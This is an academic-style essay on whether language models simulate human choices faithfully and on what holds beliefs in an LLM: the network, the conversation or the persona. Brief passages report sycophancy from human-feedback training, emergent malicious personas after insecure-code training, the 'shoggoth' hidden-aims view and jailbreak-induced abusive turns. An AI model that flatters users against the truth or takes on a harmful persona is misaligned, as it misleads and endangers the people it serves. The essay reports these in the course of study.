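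Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict people's choices between gambles. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher expected value" (the average payoff). People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, it followed the rule almost as closely, at 0.90. When it was asked to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen than its predictions for humans were.

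Reasoning step by step had a mixed effect on how accurately models predicted people's choices. For Llama 3 70B, it raised the correlation with human choices from 0.53 to 0.62 but also raised the average squared gap between predicted and actual proportions from 0.11 to 0.16. This happened because models gave the same answer each time they reasoned about the same gamble. If 60% of people take a gamble and the model always takes it, the model predicts the majority correctly but is wrong about the other 40%.

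Liu and colleagues treat the option with the higher expected value as the rational choice. But as the earlier bet on $80 or $50 showed, a cautious person can turn down a gamble with a positive average payoff without breaking any axiom, so some of the difference between people's choices and the rule may be reasonable caution. This weakens the claim about how irrational people are, but it doesn't change the finding that the models predicted people's choices inaccurately.

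People may not notice when a simulated person is too rational. In a second experiment, models and people saw another person's choices among bundles of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. Psychologists had already found that people, too, interpret others' choices as if those choices were rational. This is a good reason to check simulations against recorded behaviour instead of asking people whether the simulations look convincing.

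Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people on three psychological tasks. In one, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets part of her points on the colour. If a right guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, each point bet on red gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average even with six red boxes and four blue. Betting as much as possible would then earn the most on average. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close to that, betting about 90% of their points whatever the odds, and got the highest scores. People bet about 25% when the odds were poor and much more as the odds improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most cautious player and did worse than people.

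Another task has four decks of cards, two of which pay better in the long run. All five models beat people at finding the better decks. By the last ten rounds, people drew from the two good decks about equally, while each model drew more from one of them. Neither pattern is a mistake, since the two decks had the same long-term return. A model can therefore fail to resemble people even when the options are equally rational.

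Li and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the human players and did not ask them to imitate anyone, so the results show how the models play by default. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often answered rationally. A survey firm using such a model might get a simulated investor with realistic tastes but an unrealistically good grasp of probability.

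How accurately models imitate people also depends on the topic. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human responses, reports that models do best on surveys of opinions and worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a guess that every answer is equally common when the questions measured Machiavellianism or belief in conspiracies, views that developers train chat models not to express.

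### Fitting a model to human choices

If ordinary training makes models too rational to imitate people well, an obvious remedy is to train them on human mistakes. In *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), the dataset covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices.

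The training rewards the model for giving a high probability to whatever the participant did, right or wrong. In the invented puzzle, if the model gives probability q to the wrong answer, its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is 0.7. The penalty there is about 0.61. A model that is 99% sure of the right answer, so that q is 0.01, has a penalty of about 3.23, more than five times as large. Under this kind of training, being nearly certain of the truth is an expensive mistake.

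According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than both the original Llama and existing psychological models, including on tasks absent from its training data, so it does much more than recall old experiments. It is still closer to a model of the typical participant than of any particular one, because the dataset mostly lacks details such as age or personality, which Binz and colleagues hoped to add.

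In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz and others compare base models with fine-tuned versions from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 families. The base models predicted people's responses better in every family, at every size and for every kind of further training tested. Formatting the question as a chat made the fine-tuned models even worse. These results support the expectation that training a model towards correct answers makes it worse at imitating people's mistakes. The finding may not hold everywhere, since *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) cites a study by Guiomar and others that found the opposite in one setting.

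Researchers face an awkward choice of model because fine-tuned models follow persona prompts most closely, but their answers have moved away from the human pattern.

### Whether reasoning models simulate people better

The studies from 2026 mostly find that reasoning models are not better than other models at simulating people, even though working out what a stranger would do takes some thought.

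*OmniSimulator* (2026) tested how well several Qwen3 models could predict users' actions from long records of their past behaviour. Turning on reasoning mode brought little or no consistent improvement, and some models did worse with it. The written reasoning often consisted of generic justifications or shallow guesses about the user. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) took one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of five families and repeated experiments on how people's wishes bias their judgement. The models within each group did not behave consistently alike, so knowing whether a model was a reasoning model did not help predict its behaviour.

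Andric studied negotiation, where the choices of several simulated people build on each other. He distinguishes a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which should reproduce the range of what people plausibly do, including conceding late and accepting poor deals. Five simulated parties, including a bank, a trade association and a regulator, bargained for up to fifteen turns, and the regulator decided whatever they left unresolved.

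Negotiations ended without agreement in 179 of 180 runs with the reasoning mode off and in all 135 runs with it on. Reasoning did change how the negotiations looked. In a scenario about cutting electricity use, DeepSeek V3.2 made varied moves and softened its position in 93% of runs. No two of the fifteen runs followed the same path, but all ended in the same way. A researcher who checked only for variety in the conversations would have approved the simulation.

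The parties may have been rational not to concede, since they lost nothing by letting the regulator decide. Andric replies that simple hand-written programs following textbook strategies reached agreement in most runs under the same rules. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2 also agreed in 84 of 90 runs once they kept short running notes on concessions and open issues. These results show that agreement was possible and that refusing was not the only sensible course, but they don't show that refusing was a mistake. Andric gave the parties ranked objectives without numerical payoffs, so nobody can calculate the best move. The models failed to behave like human negotiators, and they may not have been good solvers either.

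The experiment had no human group. Andric relied on the fact that no documented kind of human bargaining always ends the same way. Comparable real negotiations over American regulations reach full consensus in about a third of cases. By that standard, the near-universal agreement among the note-taking models is also unrealistic.

### The same choices by different processes

Even a distance of zero would not show that a model reaches its choices the way people do. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), 110 people and several hundred simulated players each chose 100 times between two options, A and B. They did not know the payoffs in advance, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. In one version, A always paid nothing. B paid 1 point nine times out of ten and lost 10 points otherwise, so it lost 0.1 points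 per choice on average.

People chose B 71% of the time, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, shown the full history before each choice, chose B 74% of the time. The total variation distance between the two is only 0.03, and a researcher who compared only these rates would report that the model simulates a human bias very well.

Trial by trial, the models' choices looked quite different from people's. The models mostly avoided B right after it lost 10 points, but one trial later they had almost completely gone back to it. People who had just lost points on B chose it again 67% of the time, not much below the 78% after a gain. People who had chosen A were more likely to try B after seeing it lose (58%) than after seeing it win (48%). People were least cautious about B three trials after a loss, then became more cautious again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute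 this to people looking for patterns in the outcomes, even where there are none.

The models followed a simple rule much more closely than people did, picking whatever paid best last time. Since B paid best in nine trials out of ten, anyone following the rule will choose B about 90% of the time and will seem to neglect rare losses. When shown the full history, GPT-4o mini chose B 90% of the time, and 98% of its choices fitted the rule, compared with 67% of people's choices.

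Suppose an insurer wants to know how customers behave in the weeks after a flood. A simulator that matched people's average choice rate but not how they make choices would predict a rush to buy cover followed by an almost immediate return to normal. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small even for 2024, and Horowitz and Plonsky did not ask them to imitate people, so newer models with a persona prompt may do better. But we could not tell from the overall choice rate whether they did.

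Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for a similar gap in 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam. According to the theory they tested, a shopper values a jar of quality q and price p at

u = a·q − b·p

where a and b are the attention she gives to quality and to price. In a farm shop she thinks of jam as a treat, so a goes up relative to b and she is more likely to buy the fancy jar. In a convenience store she thinks of it as a staple and attends more to the price.

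Cues of this kind shifted every model's choices in the same direction as people's. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was described as a treat. To test whether attention had shifted too, Sun and colleagues varied prices and descriptions slightly and measured how strongly the models responded. They could do this for ten models with five pairs of cues each. The treat cue made a model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the 50 combinations. In most of the others, the model changed as people do on only one of the two features.

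The difference matters to a shop that uses simulated customers to set prices. It might correctly predict that nicer displays sell more fancy jam and still be wrong about how many customers a price rise would drive away. In four Qwen 3 models, reasoning reliably produced human-like sensitivities only for the cue that practically told the model how to think about the purchase. Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from the theory and earlier studies rather than asking people the same questions, so a direct comparison might still show a smaller gap.

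A model can also succeed as often as people overall but have different strengths and weaknesses. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people had to gather evidence and then draw a conclusion from it. They succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Several models were at least as good as people at drawing the conclusion, but every model was worse at choosing which evidence to look at.

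### Reasons that only sound right

Language models also write out reasons for the choices they simulate, but these reasons may not show why people make those choices. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that it is easy to confuse predicting what people choose, producing a plausible rationale for the choice, and identifying what caused it. A system could do the first two by guessing choices from statistical patterns and then adding a rationale, without identifying the cause.

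Suppose a model predicts that a person will refuse an even chance of winning $30 or losing $10, and adds that she is loss-averse, meaning that losses weigh more with her than equal gains. She might instead dislike uncertainty about how much she ends up with. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could give her $10 and then offer a choice between keeping it and an even chance of $40 or nothing. The possible final amounts are the same as in the first offer if she counts the $10 as hers from the start, but no outcome is now described as a loss. If she refused the first offer because of loss aversion, she may accept this one. If she cares only about the final amounts, she should refuse the second offer whenever she would refuse the first with the same $10 in hand. Wang would credit the model with explaining loss-averse choices only if its account passed tests like this one and a mere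 storyteller's account failed them.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) applies a similar standard to Centaur. It objects to treating the model's success at replicating behaviour as a sign that it shares mechanisms with the human mind. This objection does not count against Centaur as a predictor, because its training penalises wrong probabilities regardless of how the model arrives at them.

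Wang considers the objection that people's own accounts of their decisions are unreliable too. They are, so psychologists treat them as evidence that needs checking, and Wang asks only that models' accounts be treated the same way. However, *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) found that the reasons respondents gave were the best predictors of their reactions to product ideas, while simulated reasons often made the predictions worse. The model tended to repeat the product's advertised advantages even when the respondent had rejected them. For example, one respondent was put off by a product's plant-based ingredients, which were advertised as an advantage, because they doubted that such ingredients could protect well enough.

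*What People Almost Did* (2026) proposes judging a simulation by whether its combinations of situation, reasoning and action preserve the distinctions that a researcher's claim depends on. For a claim about how many people will buy a product, only the actions have to match, but a claim about why they will buy it also requires the reasoning to match, and it is hard to collect trustworthy human reasoning for comparison.

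### When a rational simulator is good enough

Defenders of simulation can accept all this and still argue that some purposes don't require copying human error. Simulating markets is the standard example, since traders who make mistakes lose money to those who don't. Simulating experts is another, since they know their field. Liu and colleagues add that an assistant should perhaps fit people's expectation that others act sensibly, and they suggest training separate models for that purpose and for imitating behaviour.

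The market argument works only if something corrects the errors. If the price of a share depends on the invented puzzle, adding more traders does not by itself correct the price, because 70% of them make the same mistake. A majority vote of 101 such people would almost never be right. But if the 30% who solve the puzzle have enough money to keep trading until the price is right, a simulator that always solves it will predict the price correctly. It will still be wrong about most of the traders, including which of them are about to lose their savings. If the 30% run out of money before the price is right, the simulator will be wrong about the price too.

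*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found a similar split in simulated groups whose members chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. A version of Llama 4 was a promising substitute for people at the group level, but not for individual decisions. That may be enough to forecast the overall rate of cooperation, but a policymaker who wants to know how people will respond to a new incentive needs the individual decisions to be right.

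Many researchers would accept simulations that capture only the average response. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that simulated responses vary 20 to 300 times less than people's, and recommends simulations for studying averages and main effects. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) puts the variability at one-twentieth of the human level and notes that less noise makes the effect of a cause, such as a breach of trust, easier to see. Simulated responses may vary even less in future, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that models become more deterministic as they become more capable.

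Low variability makes simulations less useful for estimating how many participants a real experiment needs, which is one of the uses Horton and colleagues suggest. For a given effect size, that number is proportional to the variance of the responses. If the simulated variance is one-twentieth of the human variance, researchers will plan for 20 people per group when they need 400, and the study will probably miss the effect.

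Surveys of doctors weaken the argument from expertise. Only 34% of the obstetricians in Bramwell's survey correctly interpreted a positive test result for Down's syndrome. A simulator that always applied Bayes' theorem would therefore be at a distance of at least 0.66 from these experts on a question from their own field. It would be closer to experts who rarely make mistakes, as may be true of pharmacists checking a routine dose. But the size of the gap is the experts' error rate, which we can only learn by testing them.

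## What is being judged: the model, the conversation or the simulated person

Suppose a simulated obstetrician tells one researcher that a screening test is reliable and tells another that it isn't. Anyone who calls this irrational has to say what contradicted itself. It could be the trained network, a conversation, the obstetrician character, the helpful assistant that the network simulates by default, or the whole product with its memory and tools. Authors sometimes leave this open. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) discuss whether language models are irrational or arational. They say in a footnote that they will often mean the underlying model rather than its many running copies, but they hope the choice makes no difference to their argument.

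Whether a contradiction in what a language model writes shows contradictory beliefs depends largely on whether we are judging the model, the conversation or the simulated person. A thinker has contradictory beliefs only if it believes a claim and its denial at the same time. Two conflicting statements are evidence of this only if both express what that thinker believes. Even if we grant that language models can have beliefs, we still need to know which of the three has them.

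### The network and the characters it plays

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the term "simulator" for the network together with the software that samples its words. Given a prompt that introduces a helpful assistant, a base model plays that character by continuing the text with what such an assistant would plausibly say. The characters can appear to have opinions, beliefs and goals, but according to Shanahan and colleagues the simulator has none, and there is no "true" voice behind the parts it plays.

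The simulator resembles an improviser more than an actor who has studied a part. In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A model playing the first role never settles on an object. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object. A person who did this would be cheating, but the model is not abandoning an earlier choice.

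A network's parameters are the same in every conversation, so any beliefs of its own would have to guide its answers whatever character it played. If every character, from nurse to pirate, treated a drug as safe when asked about doses and as dangerous when asked about side effects, that would be some evidence that the network itself has contradictory beliefs. The ability to argue both sides is not enough, since a library also contains books that disagree, and we don't say that the library contradicts itself.

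*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes evidence that makes a network's own beliefs harder to find. Researchers can identify a pattern in a network's internal activity that indicates whether the network represents a claim as true. Lampinen and others recently found that this pattern depends on the persona, so it may show what the current character takes to be true rather than what the network takes to be true.

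Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and said it was unclear how well the role-play account fits fine-tuned ones. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against inferring that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. The training objective alone therefore doesn't show that the network lacks beliefs.

### One conversation as an agent

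Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, separates the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which exists only within one continuous conversation. Suppose that only one party can win an election, and that we ask a model in three separate conversations for the chance that the Greens win, that the Liberals win, and that one or the other wins. It might answer 30%, 40% and 60%, which is incoherent. In a single conversation, the first two answers are part of the text that the model continues. A model that is certain of the rules of probability then has only one possible answer to the last question:

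P(Greens or Liberals) = 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70

Another conversation might begin with 20% and 45% and arrive at 65%. One network can therefore produce many context agents that disagree with one another, though each is coherent. A context agent would have contradictory beliefs if it asserted something and later denied it while still standing by the first claim. (Goldstein also offers context agents as a possible reply to the argument that models must have circular preferences.)

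Goldstein compares this with a person whose bets are coherent only when she remembers her earlier ones. It is unclear whether she has coherent beliefs or merely sticks to what she has already said.

The philosopher David Chalmers also favours the conversation. In his lecture *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes our conversation partners as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". We can attribute quasi-beliefs from behaviour without deciding whether they are real beliefs. He ties each quasi-agent to a thread of conversational memory. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he rejects the model as the conversation partner because it is an abstract object that doesn't change and behaves very differently in different contexts. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may move between data centres and one machine handles many conversations.

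Chalmers thinks the same thread continues when a company's software switches models partway through a conversation, whereas Beckmann and Butlin think that one mind has probably replaced another. When Anthropic's Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" before Claude began the line. A different model taking over after "His hunger" would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. If the first model calls a drug safe and the second calls it dangerous, then on Chalmers's view the thread has contradicted itself, but on Beckmann and Butlin's view two minds have probably disagreed, though the user might see no difference on the screen.

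The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript persists through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also consults stored intermediate results from earlier tokens. By their count, Meta's Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links when it processes the 101st token. This shows that much more than the words connects one step to the next, though a large number of links doesn't by itself amount to a belief.

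Judging whole conversations also raises a simpler difficulty. If a user asks a model to write a debate about astrology, the conversation will contain both sides. We would not call that a contradiction, because we attribute each side to a different debater.

### Personas and the default assistant

A persona has contradictory beliefs if the same character is committed to both a claim and its denial. This requires a character with enough substance to be committed to anything. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that many simulated characters have minds, but they doubt that a model told only "You are a pirate" simulates a character with one. The instruction and the model's tendency to continue text can explain its nautical clichés. If an experimenter describes a nurse only by age and occupation, that character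 may have just as little substance.

Experiments suggest that at least some personas have a stable basis inside the network. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of internal activity that control character traits. Beckmann and Butlin report a study by Lu and others, who had three models play 275 roles and compared the internal activity. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Google's Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In each model, the main dimension ran from roles that resemble a helpful assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. These findings make it easier to tell when the same persona has returned, but they don't show whether it has beliefs.

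The default assistant is the best candidate for a recurring persona. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a wish to harm people. On this account, the training examples suggest a malicious character, which the model then plays in other contexts. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant accounts for everything such a model does.

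Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates, a persona within one conversation and a persona that spans a model's conversations. If the Assistant is a single character across conversations, it contradicts itself when it tells one user that a test is reliable and another that it isn't. Its developers may be partly responsible for such contradictions. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, claims that most large laboratories specify how the assistant should behave but make almost no effort to give it a coherent character.

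The choice of what to judge matters when an experiment runs the same prompt many times. A researcher who uses a hundred runs to simulate a hundred obstetricians treats each run as a different person, so differences between the answers are ordinary disagreement between people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted such variation as irrationality, which makes sense only if all the answers belong to one subject.

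### Systems with memory and tools

Many products save notes between conversations and let the model use other software, which can change what there is to judge. Shanahan and colleagues point out that in twenty questions, the model could use such software to record its object where the guesser can't see it. The model and software together would then have committed to an object, even though the network alone had not.

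Saved notes can also conflict. Suppose an AI medical assistant has one note that a patient is allergic to penicillin and another that she has no allergies. A filing cabinet could hold both notes without believing either. The system would come closer to having contradictory beliefs if it relied on both, for example by warning the pharmacist about penicillin while telling the patient that she can take any drug. If it compares the notes and asks her which is right, it is handling bad records sensibly. If it has only the correct note but fails to look it up, it is more like someone who has forgotten.

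### A believer and a sceptic

Suppose one model plays Rosa, an astrologer, in one conversation and Dev, an astronomer, in another. Rosa says that Saturn's position at a person's birth affects their career, and Dev says it doesn't. The same network produced both statements, but neither character said both.

| Candidate | Has it contradicted itself? |
|---|---|
| Network | Only if both statements express its own beliefs |
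| Either conversation | No, because each contains only one of the claims |
| Rosa or Dev | No |
| Default assistant | No, if it was only playing two parts |
| System with memory | Only if it relies on both claims as true |

The natural defence of a network that contradicts itself is that it was playing different characters. An actor can play Iago on Monday and Othello on Tuesday without contradicting herself, because neither part expresses her opinions. But she also has opinions of her own, and we can ask her about them. On the role-play account, a base model has none. A fine-tuned model seems closer to the actor, since a user can tell it to drop the role and ask for its own view of astrology. On Marks and colleagues' account, however, the reply comes from the Assistant, which is another character.

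Some people suspect that the network behind the Assistant is a "shoggoth", a monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own aims. Marks and colleagues contrast this with a view of the network as an operating system that runs a simulation, with the Assistant as a person inside it. They leave open which view is closer to the truth. Keeling and Street reject the shoggoth view, partly because fine-tuned models behave much like base models outside conversations between a user and an assistant. If they are right, there is no actor with its own aims playing Rosa and Dev.

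A novelist is a better comparison for how a model keeps several minds apart. Marks and colleagues give an example in which a base model continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue it well, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows. A novelist who writes both Rosa and Dev does not contradict himself. But he knows about both characters and can bring them together in a later chapter, whereas nothing in Rosa's conversation gives the model access to Dev's. The novelist also decides what Rosa says, while a user can argue with the model's Rosa and perhaps talk her out of astrology. Unlike a character in a novel, she can also charge a real client money if the software gives her access to email and a bank account.

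People can change their minds without being irrational, because they give up the old belief when they adopt the new one. The network gives nothing up when it produces Rosa in one conversation and Dev in another. The two conversations can happen at the same time without influencing each other, and if we run Rosa's prompt again tomorrow, we will probably get another believer. The comparison with people works better within a conversation. If a user shows Rosa a study and she abandons astrology because of it, she has changed her mind in much the way a person would.

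Chalmers draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and home. If a worker believed something at work and denied it at home, we might hesitate to say that anyone had contradictory beliefs. It is even less natural to combine the beliefs of Rosa and Dev, because they may share neither values nor manner, while a severed worker keeps one body and much of one personality.

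### When one character contradicts himself

Suppose instead that a model plays Carl, the witness to a fire, in a single conversation. Carl says he was at home all evening. Ten minutes later he says he watched the fire from the street, and he doesn't notice the conflict. The prompt may have described Carl as a confused old man, in which case he is confused and the model is playing him well. But the model may have lost track of what Carl said earlier.

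Marks and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have been mistaken too. In one slip they describe, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the model expected the Assistant both to say "no" to simple arithmetic questions and to be knowledgeable, like an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

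Generating the reply again is a useful first step in finding the source of an error. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model that is making things up will give widely varying answers, while one playing an honest but misinformed character will repeat the same error. A deceptive character may also give one listener consistent answers, but it will tell different stories to listeners who know different things. A repeated error doesn't prove that the model is playing a character, however, because a bias can also produce the same error repeatedly. Marks and colleagues, for example, attribute Haiku's mistake to a strong bias towards "no".

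Changing only the character is more informative. Suppose confused Carl contradicts himself in 60 of 100 runs, and a Carl whom the prompt describes as careful and clear-headed does so in 5. If the model slips equally often in both versions, slips account for only about 5 of the 60 contradictions, and the role explains the rest. If careful Carl instead contradicts himself in 58 runs, the model probably can't keep his story straight.

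The researcher can then end the role-play and ask the model to list Carl's statements and mark any that conflict. This test uses a distinction Millière and Buckner take from cognitive science, between performance (what a system does on a task) and competence (what it is capable of). A model that finds the conflict has the competence to avoid it, so if it still made careful Carl contradict himself, something interfered with its performance. If the model can't find the conflict, it probably didn't plan it.

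A prompt may also call for mistakes without mentioning them, since faithfully simulated witnesses should contradict themselves about as often as real ones do.

Whom we blame for a contradiction depends on its source. In Arthur Conan Doyle's first Sherlock Holmes novel, Dr Watson has a war wound in his shoulder, and in the second it is in his leg. Readers conclude that Conan Doyle forgot, not that Watson is deluded about his own body. If Carl's contradiction is a similar slip, we should fault the model's work rather than Carl's reasoning. But Conan Doyle could have told us where he meant the wound to be, whereas there may be no fact about where Carl really was, just as there was no chosen object in the game of twenty questions.

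Conflicting statements in a conversation sometimes come from different characters. When users "jailbreak" a model, or use a prompt to get around its training, its behaviour may change abruptly. Keeling and Street suggest that a new character may then have replaced the old one, whereas they compare gradual drift to the way a person changes over a lifetime. A polite assistant that turns abusive after a jailbreak may therefore not have contradicted itself, even though the user still sees the same name on the screen.

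### Whether a fictional character can be irrational

All this assumes that we can judge Carl. Someone might object that he doesn't exist, and so has no beliefs, preferences or intentions to judge. Mallory (2023) holds a related view in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a game of make-believe. On this view, Carl, like a puppet, hasn't really contradicted himself.

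We often judge whether fictional people are rational. Othello is irrational to conclude from a handkerchief and another man's word that his wife is unfaithful, and a student who wrote that Othello had weighed the evidence carefully would be wrong. These judgements are about Othello within the play, so they don't imply that an irrational general really exists. We can judge Carl in the same way if the conversation settles enough about what he believes.

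This is enough for some research. A psychologist who wants to know whether simulated witnesses make human mistakes can score Carl's statements as she would score those of a character in a play. She can't conclude from the scores that the network, or anything else, holds irrational beliefs, because a character can express beliefs that nobody holds.

Other writers reject the comparison with fiction. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out that Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* can't respond to his readers, whereas a model responds to a user's own words. It calls such conversation partners virtual but no less real. Chalmers's example is an online shopping cart, which exists even though it runs on many machines. The example shows that something can be real without being a single physical object, but it doesn't show that norms of rationality apply to it, since a shopping cart can't be irrational.

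Keeling and Street rely on interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the best way to predict its behaviour. They argue that the characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons don't meet this standard, because we can predict the game just as well from the beliefs and aims of the players, which also explain what happens when someone steps out of character. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, falls even further short, because physics predicts everything it does. A simulated character differs from both if attributing beliefs to it is the best way to predict its behaviour and no player with a mind controls it.

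If they are right, a sufficiently detailed Carl could himself be irrational, not just irrational within a story. But they argue only that this plausibly follows from interpretationism, not that interpretationism is true. Their case also depends on the network containing no mind, or "shoggoth", that plays Carl the way a person plays a Dungeons & Dragons character. Anyone who believes there is such a mind should judge it instead of Carl.

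## Whether a model's outputs express beliefs

A person who says "This test is reliable" may believe it, but she may also be lying, reading the words off a card or rehearsing a play. We can use the sentence to criticize her beliefs only if it expresses one of them. Likewise, if a language model's sentences don't express beliefs, a researcher can show that the sentences are false or conflict with each other, but can't use them to show that the model falls short of a standard of theoretical rationality.

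Hofweber and colleagues consider it too simple to argue that models have beliefs because they seem to know things. The argument is that a model that reliably names Paris as the capital of France seems to know that it is, and nearly all philosophers agree that anyone who knows something also believes it. Tracks in the snow show which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know this. A model could likewise carry information about France without knowing it.

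### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. For base models they answer no. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. An internal state of a model is defective only if it does badly at what it is supposed to do.
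3. A base model's internal states are supposed to help predict the next token.
4. A state can help with that while representing the world falsely.
5. So a base model's states are not defective simply because they are false, and therefore they are not beliefs.

The first premise distinguishes believing from imagining. I make no mistake if I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, but I do if I believe it, even if the belief gives me confidence in the kitchen. To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose the training text often repeats the myth that bulls hate red. A base model that represents bulls as hating red may predict this text better than one that represents them correctly.

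The conclusion covers only base models. Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which a model could acquire truth as a standard. Developers could fine-tune it on human ratings that reward truthful answers, connect it to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or train it on text that they selected for being true. Text that happens to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do. A base model does what it is supposed to do when it completes "Bulls hate the colour" with "red", but a model fine-tuned for truthfulness fails if it tells a user the same falsehood. Hofweber and colleagues conclude only that such models might well have beliefs.

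### What training rewards

Raters can reward only what they believe is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the obstetricians in Bramwell's survey rated a model's interpretations of a positive test result for Down's syndrome, and each rewarded the answer that matched their own. Only about 34% would reward the correct answer. A state that tracks raters' opinions is rewarded as much as one that tracks the truth when the raters are right, and more when they are wrong.

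People's ratings of a model's answers can also depend on what they like to hear. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites work by Sharma and others on models trained with human feedback. These models tended to agree with the user's position whether or not it was true, probably because raters had preferred agreeable answers.

Human learning has similar flaws. A teacher can correct only what she thinks is wrong, yet her pupils still form beliefs. A test marked with a faulty answer key is still meant to find out who knows the right answers. Similarly, if developers collect ratings to make a model truthful, truth could be the standard even where the raters make mistakes. But this defence assumes that the developers' purpose sets the standard. If the standard depends instead on which states earned rewards, agreement with raters fits the training history better than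 truth does.

Which of these matters depends on how a network acquires a function. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, compare an orange juicer with a heart. The juicer's function is to extract juice because its designers intended it to do that, and the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did. Neither explanation quite fits a language model, which has no ancestors and whose developers don't choose its individual parameters. Cappelen and Dever propose that a model's training history gives it functions in a similar way, since training keeps settings that score well and changes those that score badly. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a similar view. They note that genetic mutations are random whereas training adjusts parameters to reduce errors, but they see no reason why this difference should matter.

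If natural selection gave hearts a function, there is little reason to deny that training can give a network one. That function would come from what the training rewarded rather than what the developers hoped for, which makes the problem with human feedback harder to dismiss. Rewarding correct answers partly solves this problem. A program that checks sums rewards the right total regardless of what raters think, but no program can check most of what a nurse might say to a patient.

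Cappelen and Dever also think that training on ordinary text already gives a model the aim of truth. Millions of people wrote that text intending to say something true, which made it largely true, and training on it led the model to produce largely true text. Cappelen and Dever compare this with children, who grow up among people who mostly tell the truth. But adults correct a child who calls a whale a fish, whereas training corrects a base model only for departing from the text, whether that text is an encyclopedia or a novel. The writers' intentions explain why the model's output is often true, but they don't by themselves make truth the standard for its internal states.

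An analogy from biology poses a stronger challenge to the argument about base models. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies, and according to one family of theories, this is why the states represent such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training to predict text can likewise select for states that track the world, because tracking the world helps predict what people write about it.

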